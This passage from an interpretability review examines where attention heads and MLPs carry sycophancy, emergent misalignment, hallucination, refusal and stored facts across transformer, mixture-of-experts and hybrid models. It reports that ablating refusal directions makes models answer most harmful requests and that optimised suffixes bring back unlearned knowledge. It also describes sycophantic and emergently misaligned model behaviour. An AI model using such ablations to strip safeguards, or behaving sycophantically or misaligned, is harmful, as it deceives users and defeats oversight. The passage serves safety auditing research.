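*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines when a user's opinion starts to influence the answer. The researchers used four-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". One layer at a time, they patched the last token's residual stream from the run without the opinion into the run with it.

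In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. A readout through the output vocabulary, the kind of measurement used for the refusal scores described earlier, showed no preference for any answer until layer 17. For about five layers, the opinion was affecting the outcome in a form the readout couldn't detect.

To check that the model retrieves its answer at layer 17, the researchers ran the same questions without an opinion and swapped the labels of two answers, so the model had to give a different letter for the same correct answer. Patching before layer 17 had almost no effect on this change, so the earlier effect was specific to the opinion.

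They then patched individual heads. Replacing the outputs of only four early heads lowered the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The rate starts at 100% because they kept only questions on which the model was sycophantic. The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where replacing ten heads lowered the rate to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

Ablation supported the result. Setting a single early attention head to zero in Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when a wrong opinion was present, and lowered it by at most 6 points when none was.

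These heads seem to carry a pointer to the answer the user prefers, and later layers use it to look up that answer in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues copied an early head's output into an unrelated question, the wrong answer from the original question became only slightly more likely. Copying the output of a later head that retrieves answers had about five times the effect.

The early part of this mechanism resembles refusal, because attention brings in the information that later layers act on. The later part looks different, because attention heads also retrieve the answer. This may be partly due to the task, since a head can copy the answer to a multiple-choice question from the prompt, but the word "Sorry" usually isn't in a harmful request.

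MLPs may still matter at either stage, because Chen and colleagues searched only the heads. In one version of the test, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, and eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. The model had to connect the description with hydrogen, and MLPs could have done this before or after those heads acted.

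Post-training also had a different effect here than on refusal, where the clearest change was in how strongly MLPs write. It more than doubled the effect of the early heads but left the answer-retrieving heads almost unchanged. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were already among the ten strongest in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

### "Are you sure?" uses different heads

Chen and colleagues also tested objections that name no alternative, such as "Are you sure?", the kind Genadi and colleagues had used. Only four of the ten most important early heads were also in the top ten when the user stated an opinion, and the heads' effects in the two settings had a correlation of 0.27. When the user instead named a wrong answer in a second turn, the correlation with the stated-opinion setting was 0.73. Several of the heads that mattered only for "Are you sure?" carried strong information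 about the model's original correct answer and apparently helped suppress it.

An auditor who located the heads for stated opinions and disabled them could therefore pass a model that still changes its answers after a vague objection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vague objection changed 38.6% of answers, while an opinion stated along with the question changed 32.8%. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer after the vague objection only 0.8% of the time, which left 12 usable examples, too few to study its heads. If two forms of sycophancy depend on different heads in one model, there is little reason to expect a single map to cover sycophancy, refusal and deception.

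### Narrow training that spreads

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area starts giving harmful answers in unrelated areas. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, produced it in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B by training one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

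The researchers first found a direction in the residual stream that separated misaligned from aligned answers. They then copied the output of each of the 368 attention heads before layer 23 from the misaligned model into the original one, and ranked the heads by how far this moved the stream along that direction at layer 23. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

Next, they let each misaligned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. As a control, they replaced random heads from the same layers. A separate language model judged whether the answers were misaligned:

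| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the heads did more than keep the text readable. The evidence comes from nine test prompts with 16 answers each, which leaves wide uncertainty. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 25.7 to 50.0 percentage points in the finance model and from 5.6 to 27.1 in the medical model.

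Haseeb and Tahir trained additions to both the attention and the MLP weights but ranked only attention heads, so their result doesn't show that emergent misalignment is in attention. A head's output depends on its input from the residual stream, so replacing that output also removes the effect of any earlier MLP change that passes through the head. The experiment might have given the same result even if training had changed mainly the MLPs.

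In their own measurements, the five heads explain only part of the shift towards misalignment. Copying all five into the original model moved the residual stream along the misalignment direction by 0.016 in the medical case, 0.042 in finance and 0.038 in sports. The full differences between the original and misaligned models were 0.076, 0.087 and 0.073. The heads therefore account for about 22%, 48% and 52% of the shift, and the rest must come from other heads, MLPs or combinations of components.

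A simple check would be to switch off all the MLP additions, and then separately all the attention additions. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) did this for a model trained to reason. Removing the attention additions lowered the model's scores, but it still did better than before training. Removing the MLP additions lowered them severely, and on one of the three tests the model did worse than before training. Emergent misalignment might not follow the same pattern, but the same experiment would show whether five heads account for most of it.

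Attention can also affect broader personality traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering attention outputs in several middle layers of Gemma-3-12B strongly amplified these traits without making the text less coherent. In layer 24, steering three heads was enough to increase them significantly. This result makes it more plausible that a few heads matter for emergent misalignment, but it doesn't show which weights the harmful training changed.

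### Questions about things that don't exist

The best evidence for the role of MLPs outside harmful requests comes from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, which tested Gemma 2-2B on questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". MLPs contributed 5.66 times as much as attention along the direction that separates invented from real entities.

That ratio depends on how the researchers chose the direction. They built the direction from the output vocabulary, as the difference between words that open a cautious answer, such as "Unfortunately", and words that open a confident one, such as "The" or "Paris". A component scores highly if it pushes the stream towards cautious words. The ratio is therefore closer to a refusal-writing score than to a measure of whether the model recognises the invention.

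Attention does just as well on a measure of recognition. The output of a single head in layer 9 perfectly separated invented from real entities (AUC of 1). The MLPs made their large contributions much later, between layers 18 and 25. This resembles the pattern for refusal, where early attention carries a readable signal and late MLPs do most of the writing.

However, the writing often fails to produce a refusal. Gemma 2-2B made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. The direction that detects these entities is almost perpendicular (about 83 degrees) to the one that promotes refusal. Steering along the vocabulary-based detection direction lowered the rate of made-up answers to about 40%, but steering along one derived from the model's activations raised it.

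The researchers got better results by turning the vocabulary-based direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for subtly invented ones. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities. It isn't clear that the angle itself matters, because in an earlier trial on 20 invented entities every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced refusal rates between 80% and 90%.

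Interventions on components were less informative. Removing the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the two kinds of question changed nothing, but the MLPs that contributed most were in later layers. The rise in correct refusals after removing late attention, described earlier, may amount to only three more correct answers, because the published percentages are consistent with a set of 20 questions. The study doesn't report removing the late MLPs alone, which would be the most direct test of whether their signal matters.

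Another model with the same geometry behaved differently. In Llama-3.2-1B, the detection and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular, yet the model refused all the questions about invented entities. An auditor couldn't have predicted this from the angle between the directions and would have had to test the model on the questions.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model can decline a question because it doesn't know the answer or because answering would be harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for a fictional character's phone number and another for a neighbour's, while the remaining two ask similar questions that the model can safely answer.

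Safety refusals and knowledge refusals shift the residual stream in similar directions, with cosine similarity peaking at 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. But a probe trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. An auditor who trained a refusal probe on questions the model can't answer would get a poor safety monitor.

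The signals specific to each kind of refusal separate sharply only in the last layers, and attention heads and MLPs both contribute. Removing the ten attention heads most aligned with the knowledge-specific direction reduced the signal along it more than removing random heads did. Removing single MLPs near the end of the network also reduced this signal, more for knowledge refusals than for safety refusals. The MLP effect was smaller in the Gemma model.

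These tests measured movement along a direction, so they don't show that removing the heads or MLPs would change what the model writes. The researchers tested behaviour only by steering the residual stream, which increased refusals strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. They also compared ten heads with one MLP at a time, so the results are weak evidence about which component type contributes more.

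The two kinds of refusal may overlap here, but have near-perpendicular directions in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, because the studies selected different cases. The matched prompts include only questions that all six models refused correctly, while Gemma 2-2B usually failed to refuse. A model may detect an invented entity without starting the process that both kinds of refusal share. Because knowledge refusals partly reuse the mechanism for refusing harmful requests, they are not an independent test of whether the division of labour is general.

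### What a fair comparison would need

The table shows how unevenly researchers have tested the two component types:

| Behaviour | Component types tested | Where the signal was readable | Where intervention worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to "Are you sure?" (Genadi and colleagues) | Attention heads and MLPs | Residual stream, MLPs and some heads | Selected heads, clearly in one of two models |
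| Choosing answers that agree with the user (O'Brien and colleagues) | Attention heads and MLP neurons | MLP inputs | MLP neurons, on two of three subjects |
| Adopting a stated opinion (Chen and colleagues) | Attention heads only | Early heads | Early heads |
| Emergent misalignment (Haseeb and Tahir) | Attention heads only | Residual stream | Five heads in each model |
| Inventing facts (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*) | Attention and MLPs | Both | Residual stream, and possibly late attention |
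| Refusing for lack of knowledge (*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*) | Attention heads and MLPs, but not their effect on behaviour | Residual stream | Residual stream |

A fair test would apply the same operations to several behaviours in one model. Llama-3.1-8B would be a sensible choice because researchers have already studied refusal and sycophancy in it. The experimenters would need to intervene on both attention and MLPs, spend equal effort on finding the best settings for each, and match the interventions by how much they disturb ordinary text. They would also need random controls for each component type and enough prompts to measure changes in what the model writes.

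Studies of other behaviours should test both adding a signal and removing it, because a signal can produce a behaviour when added without being necessary for it. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding directions for two forms of sycophancy to neutral runs reproduced 98% and 86% of the behavioural shift. Removing the same kind of direction from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%, apparently because the model held the information in more than one place.

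The most direct test would repeat the patch-and-restore experiment that Weng and colleagues ran on refusal. For sycophancy, researchers would patch the attention updates from a run in which the user states a wrong opinion into a run without one, then hold the later MLPs at their original values. If the model went back to the correct answer, the opinion would be acting through MLPs, as harm largely does in refusal. If it still gave the wrong answer, auditors could not assume that attention and MLPs divide the work in sycophancy as they do in refusal.

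## Does the division of labour hold across model architectures?

An auditor who has mapped where one model detects harm and produces refusals can reuse that map on other models only if attention and MLPs play the same roles there, in roughly the same layers. Researchers have compared models most closely on factual recall, rather than on harm detection or refusal.

### The standard account of factual recall

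Consider the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues described how GPT-style models complete such a sentence:

1. At the last token of the subject, "Tower", early MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream, including many facts the prompt doesn't ask for.
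2. Attention carries the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position read the enriched subject and copy the attribute that fits the relation, "Paris".

Weng and colleagues found roughly the reverse order for refusal, with attention carrying the signal early and MLPs writing the result late.

### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested the account on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embedding so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the clean output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token did the most to recover the answer. In Qwen models, restoring early attention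 also had a large effect.

They then asked which sublayers the recovery depends on. After restoring the clean state, they reset the most influential attention or MLP layers to their noisy values. The table gives the share of the recovery that this removed:

| Model | Attention reset | MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

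In the test, Qwen appears to depend on MLPs for recall as much as the other models do, but Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates attention's role, because information blocked at one attention layer can take another route.

They therefore used a harsher intervention, a knockout, which sets either the attention updates or the MLP updates at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then measured what share of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were close in meaning to words that appear with the subject in Wikipedia. This share fell sharply in most GPT models when they knocked out early MLPs, and in most Qwen models when they knocked out early attention.

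Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models concentrate factual recall in early attention. But the knockout doesn't show that attention stores the facts. At the token "Tower", only attention can supply "Eiffel". Without it, the MLPs there get no information about which tower the prompt means, so they would fail to retrieve its facts even if they store them. The Qwen results are therefore also consistent with attention assembling the subject and MLPs looking up its facts. Which explanation is right matters for editing stored facts, because edits usually target MLPs.

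The pattern can also differ within a model family. Knocking out early MLPs did the most damage to Llama-3.1-8B, while knocking out early attention did the most damage to Llama-3.2-3B. An auditor who tested one of these models and assumed the other worked the same way would have been wrong.

The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further, and in the restoration test they resembled the models they came from. A map of factual recall may therefore remain more accurate after further training than after a change of base model.

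Choe and colleagues leave the cause open, suggesting differences in design or in how the models split names into tokens. Training may also matter. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B differ somewhat internally although their attention layers are similar, and they suspect that pretraining data and procedures contribute. If so, an auditor can't tell from a model's published design whether earlier findings about what each layer type does still apply.

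### The same roles in different layers

For refusal, the roles of attention and MLPs carry over between transformer families better than their locations do. Weng and colleagues found stronger refusal writing by MLPs than by attention in all 18 of their instruct models. But when they chose the layers for their interventions, the choice varied widely:

| Model | Number of layers | Attention layers where harm was most readable | MLP layers selected for refusal writing |
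|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11–13 | 14–18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18–21 | 21–23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 38–39 | 39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18–23 | 28–31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | 25–28 | 32–35 |

The two Qwen3 models differ only in size, yet the selected attention layers are halfway through one and at the very end of the other. An auditor who reused the layer positions from the smaller model, even scaled for depth, would examine the wrong part of the larger one.

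Some of this variation may be noise. When Weng and colleagues repeated the selection for Llama-3.1-8B with half as many prompts, the selected MLP layers changed from 14–18 to 22–23. Since the selection can shift that far within one model, differences between models are weak evidence that the models work differently. An auditor should reselect the layers for each model and check that the selection is stable before relying on it.

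### Models with many small MLPs

The experts in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, write refusal much as ordinary MLPs do. But in such models a router picks which experts process each token, so auditors can also ask whether a few experts specialise in safety.

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared how often routers picked each expert for harmful and harmless prompts. In OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts for each token in a layer, some experts were picked at clearly different rates for the two kinds of prompt. Such experts were much harder to find in Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. The study suggests that when a model has a few large experts, each must handle many kinds of text.

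The system prompt also affects the result. The study used entropy to measure how evenly the routing differences were spread, with higher values meaning a more even spread. For the router's top choice, OLMoE's entropy rose from 1.66 without a system prompt to 2.40 with one taken from Llama 2. Mixtral's was above 3 in both cases. An auditor who located OLMoE's "safety experts" without a system prompt might find them less distinct in a deployed product, which usually has a system prompt.

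Routing frequencies have the same weakness as attention patterns. They show which experts run, but not what those experts add to the residual stream or whether refusal depends on it.

### How hybrid models differ

A larger change is to replace some of the attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers. Such a layer keeps a summary of the text so far, which it updates at each token and uses to compute its output. The summary has a fixed size, so it loses detail as the text gets longer.

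In the notation of Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, the summary S changes at token t as follows:

S_t = S_(t−1) A_t + v_t B_t

Here A_t controls how much of the old summary remains, v_t carries the new token's content, and B_t controls how the layer writes that content into the summary. Attention instead keeps a separate key and value for every token within its range, so its memory is exact but grows with the text.

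Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers to save memory and run faster. Recurrent layers also add updates to the residual stream, so auditors can still use probes and ablation. But recurrent layers move information between positions without producing the usual attention patterns, so an auditor who inspects only those patterns would miss it.

Developers can convert an existing transformer into a hybrid instead of training one from scratch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace some of the transformer's attention layers with state-space layers, train these to imitate the originals, and then train the whole model further. This takes less than 0.5% of the original number of pretraining tokens. Reusing the transformer's audit for the hybrid would be risky, even though the hybrid starts with the transformer's MLPs and remaining attention layers. The conversion replaces some of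 the layers that deliver information to the MLPs, and the later training can change the layers that were kept.

### Retrieval without attention

The strongest evidence for specialization in hybrids comes from Michalak and Abreu's *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025). They tested whether AI21 Labs' Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma could find a fact hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text.

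All three models scored 0% when all their attention heads were switched off while they wrote their answers. The models had read the text with attention working normally, but their recurrent layers couldn't supply the fact afterwards. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a technique that helps recurrent models, didn't restore retrieval.

Keeping only the most focused 15% or so of Jamba's attention heads left retrieval nearly intact and lowered its score on the MMLU exam questions by about 6 points. Removing all attention lowered the MMLU score by about 42 points, but lowered the score on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, by only 6.6. The 15% figure is approximate because the paper reports near-perfect retrieval with five heads per layer in one place and a collapse at six in another.

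Michalak and Abreu also changed the attention weights in the smaller RecurrentGemma while it answered:

| What attention could read while answering | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| Everything, as normal | 50.3% |
| Everything except the hidden fact | 3.7% |
| Only the hidden fact, with the original weights | 85.7% |
| Only the hidden fact, with equal weights on its tokens | 3.7% |

The last row shows that attention patterns can mislead auditors. The heads attended to the right words, but retrieval failed as badly as when they couldn't attend to those words at all. How a head distributes its attention among the words of a phrase can matter as much as whether it attends to the phrase.

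Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. They show that attention is necessary, but they never removed the recurrent layers, so they can't rule out that those layers also contribute. These layers might, for example, prepare the information that attention later retrieves.

### When researchers remove the recurrent layers

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of layer in turn from two models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs attention and a recurrent path side by side in each of its 36 blocks.

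| Model and removed part | MMLU score | Perplexity, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, nothing | 48.9% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5, recurrent layers | 25.0% | 35,200 |
| Qwen3.5, attention layers | 21.4% | 82 |
| Falcon-H1, nothing | 56.8% | 1 |
| Falcon-H1, recurrent paths | 22.4% | 53 |
| Falcon-H1, attention paths | 22.8% | 3.2 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a score near 25% is no better than guessing. Both models need both kinds of layer to answer these questions, but they rely much more on the recurrent layers to predict ordinary text.

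The Qwen3.5 comparison is uneven because the researchers skipped whole layers, including their MLPs. Removing the recurrent layers therefore removed 18 of the model's 24 MLPs, while removing the attention layers removed only 6. Skipping 18 random layers lowered average benchmark scores about as much as skipping the 18 recurrent ones, so the accuracy results can't separate the effect of layer type from that of the amount removed. Falcon-H1 gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers switched off one path and left the MLPs in place. The difference in perplexity remained but was much smaller.

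Wang and colleagues studied a related ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists several countries with their capitals. Averaging the outputs of certain heads over such prompts gives a function vector, which can make a model name capitals without any examples. They added these vectors to two small hybrids, Hymba and Zamba2. Vectors from attention heads improved performance strongly, while vectors from the recurrent layers helped only a little.

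All three studies found that in hybrid models, attention does work that the recurrent layers don't take over. Attention mostly helps the model use specific material from the prompt, while general fluency depends on it less. But the split isn't strict. In Hymba, adding function vectors to both kinds of layer worked better than adding them to attention alone. Mamba, a purely recurrent model, also has effective function vectors, so recurrent layers can do this job when a model has no attention. An auditor therefore can't infer a layer's role from its type alone.

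The results are also weakest on the tasks closest to safety. Wang and colleagues tested a second group of tasks, which require understanding a passage and include classifying hate speech. Function vectors had much less effect on these tasks, and adding those from the recurrent layers made both hybrids perform worse. A map of layer roles based on retrieving facts or naming capitals may be of little use for understanding how a hybrid recognises a harmful request.

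### Refusal in recurrent and hybrid models

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied refusal in models including Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has neither attention nor separate MLPs. It still refuses harmful requests, so refusal doesn't require a division of labour between attention and MLPs, even if transformers rely on one.

They asked whether such different models represent refusal in a similar way. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts and found the rotation R that best maps one set onto the other:

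minimise ‖R X_Llama − X_Falcon‖, with RᵀR = I

A rotation turns the whole space without stretching or reshaping it, so it can't easily create a match between unrelated representations. Removing Llama's rotated refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction raised it to 41.5%, while removing a random direction left it almost unchanged at 9.0%. An auditor may therefore be able to transfer a refusal direction from one architecture to another, even where their components have no counterparts.

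In Zamba2-7B, which mixes Mamba layers with attention, the effect depended on where they removed the direction. The unmodified model answered 8.9% of harmful requests:

| Where the direction was removed | Answered after removing the refusal direction | Answered after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba outputs | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Attention outputs | 16.7% | 8.9% |

An auditor who tested only the attention layers would conclude that refusal in this model is hard to disrupt. The studies of retrieval and of learning from examples would have led the auditor to test those layers.

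Removing the refusal direction mattered much more in Zamba2's Mamba layers than in its attention layers. This may partly be because Mamba layers greatly outnumber attention layers, so the intervention reached more places. Adding the direction to either kind of layer can increase refusal. It lowered the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 31.7% to zero at the attention outputs and to 5.0% at the Mamba outputs.

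Harm was easier to detect reliably at the attention outputs than at the Mamba outputs. Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes to flag harmful prompts, but at first these also flagged every harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak. Training on such examples fixed the problem at the attention outputs but not at the Mamba outputs. This loosely resembles the pattern in transformers, in that attention is better for recognising harm and another component type matters more for refusal. However, the result comes from a single version of one model, and the comparison leaves out its MLPs.

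The same study also bears on the view that the residual stream is enough. In both Mistral-7B and Falcon-Mamba, a refusal direction estimated from layer updates worked about equally well whether the researchers added it to the updates or to the stream. A direction estimated from the stream often made the output incoherent. Arditi and colleagues did control refusal with directions from the stream in 13 transformers, so the problem may partly be the strength of the intervention. Still, a stream-based method may not work on a new architecture with its old settings.

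### Is the weak case in the refusal study a hybrid?

Qwen3.5-9B, the model in which restoring MLPs blocked little of attention's effect on refusal, is a hybrid. Borobia and colleagues describe the Qwen3.5 family as mixing DeltaNet and attention layers, and Weng and colleagues list a DeltaNet layer among the places where they intervened.

Weng and colleagues note that results vary between architectures but don't identify a cause. The architecture may explain the weak result, but so may the size of the intervention. With reasoning off, they appear to have patched one DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-9B, but three or four attention layers in each of the other models. Patching fewer layers would tend to have a smaller effect, whatever the architecture. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to patch several DeltaNet layers and several attention layers in the same model.

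Other measurements suggest that the division partly holds in the Qwen3.5 family. Three of Weng and colleagues' 18 pairs are Qwen3.5 models, and these followed the general pattern for both recognising harm and writing refusals. But on identical text, net MLP writing rose only from 0.66 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 1.06 in the instruct version, compared with a rise from 4.89 to 14.65 in Qwen2.5-7B.

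There is still little evidence about safety behaviour inside hybrid models, and the evidence on refusal comes mainly from Zamba2 and Qwen3.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage probes worked on Qwen3.5-397B, but they read the residual stream, so they don't show which kind of layer supplied the signal. For now, auditors of hybrids should treat recurrent layers as a third component type and test them separately, because a check designed for attention and MLPs could miss most of the layers that move information between positions in the text.

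## Does editing only the MLPs remove what the model knows?

A developer may want a model to forget something, such as a person's address or the steps for making a toxin. Rewriting the model's early MLPs often leaves the old answer in the model, even though these edits pass their usual tests almost perfectly. In the standard account of factual recall, early MLPs supply the facts about a subject, so rewriting them should replace the fact.

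### How an MLP edit works

The best-known editing methods are ROME (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) and its successor MEMIT. Both use causal tracing to choose which layers to change, the same noise-and-restore method that Choe and colleagues later applied to Qwen and Llama models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The Space Needle is in the city of", where the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a few neighbouring MLPs at one token raised it to 0.5, that would recover about 54% of the lost probability. Averaged over many facts, recovery is greatest for early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject.

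The edit itself treats the MLP's output matrix W as a memory. As Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe it, the neuron activations at the last subject token form a key k, and the MLP's output v = Wk is the value stored under that key. To replace Seattle with Portland, the editor first searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Portland". The editor then adds a matrix Δ to W so that the same key produces the new value. In its simplest form:

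Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W + Δ by k gives exactly v*. For another subject, with activations j, the output changes in proportion to k · j, so the edit barely affects subjects whose activations are very different from k. In practice, ROME and MEMIT also use statistics about other keys to limit side effects. ROME changes one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert hundreds of facts at once.

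This calculation doesn't directly target the old answer. Making "Portland" more likely on the edit prompt makes "Seattle" less likely there, but the edited weights are still the original W plus Δ, and any copy of the fact elsewhere in the model remains.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME worked there. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result explained only another 0.1 percentage points.

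Part of the reason is that ROME worked well at nearly every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same result for other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing did predict success to some extent, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

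Tracing placed many of GPT-J's facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If edits to almost any layer can override a fact, a successful edit at one layer gives an auditor little evidence of where the model stores that fact.

Park and Jo studied this question in masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In one such model, LLaDA, edits worked best in the layers where tracing found the most information, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing found little. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream.

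These correlations compare groups of layers averaged over many facts, so they aren't comparable with the GPT-J figures, which concern single facts. But the correlations do show that an auditor can't assume tracing will find the best place to edit in a new model.

Park and Jo also found that CounterFact, the standard dataset, barely tests longer answers, because about 98% of its replacement answers are a single token long. On a dataset with longer answers, edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time for one-token answers but only 27% of the time for four-token answers. For Llama-3-8B, a comparable left-to-right model, the success rate fell only from 98% to 89%. A correction to the method raised LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers to 73%.

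### When the old answer comes back

A harder test is to mention the old answer in the prompt. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the example of editing Llama-3-8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but goes back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. They call this *superficial editing*.

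They tried three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one above. The table shows how often the old answer returned in Llama-3-8B after edits by four methods that change MLP weights:

| Method | Edit success without a prefix | Old answer returns: Wikipedia | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
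| MEMIT | 100% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 95–99.5% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues built the AlphaEdit test from cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or an older method. The figure of 72.53% therefore shows that AlphaEdit usually fails on facts where those methods failed, not how often it fails in ordinary use. The study found a higher rate for MEMIT in Qwen2.5-14B, where the old answer returned after 79.5% of edits when the prefix repeated it.

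### Following the answer through the layers

Xie and colleagues averaged their internal measurements over many edits. The president example can illustrate the average pattern in Llama-3-8B:

1. At "States", the last word of the subject, the early layers of the edited model build up the new answer. With the Biden question in front, "Trump" is weaker there, for example in layers 5 to 15. "Biden" is weaker still, so the old answer hasn't returned yet.
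2. At "is", the last word of the prompt, the model prepares its reply. The researchers copied the residual stream at this position from the run with the prefix into the run without it. In later layers, this made the old answer more probable than the new one.
3. Late attention appears to supply the old answer. When the researchers applied the vocabulary matrix to the outputs of single heads, a few heads between layers 23 and 31 strongly favoured it.
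4. The same readout gives "Biden" a lower probability in each MLP's output than in its input.

The comparison suggests that MLPs aren't the main source of the old answer, but it doesn't show that they lower its score. The model adds the MLP's output to the stream, so an output that favours "Biden" only weakly might still raise that answer's score.

Interventions support the role of attention. When Xie and colleagues switched off selected late attention sublayers in the run with the prefix, copying that run's residual stream no longer put the old answer ahead. Removing only the heads that most favoured the old answer was less effective, and the old answer stayed ahead on average in all six combinations of model and editing method. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, for example, removing these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from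 16.5% to 20.7%. Other components may also carry the old answer, or may make up for the missing heads. The researchers don't report removing random heads for comparison.

Copying is also a simpler explanation than stored knowledge. All three kinds of prefix normally name the old answer, and attention heads are good at copying words from a prompt. A model that had never known who was president might say "Joe Biden" after reading the name several times. A prefix that named a third politician would test this, but Xie and colleagues don't report such a control. Their main result is therefore better evidence that edits are fragile than that the model still stores the old fact.

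Their extension to *unlearning*, which means training a model to lose knowledge without replacing it, partly avoids this problem. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B to forget 50 real-world subjects by gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make unwanted text less likely. They then kept 50 questions that the models normally declined to answer but did answer when an optimised string of tokens was added at the end. Such a string doesn't have to name the answer, although the researchers searched for strings that would elicit it.

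Late attention heads again carried the old answer. Removing the most important 10% of these heads' output directions lowered the probability of the answer's first token from 54.0% to 29.0%. As before, the sample contains only cases where forgetting had failed.

### Recovering old answers without naming them

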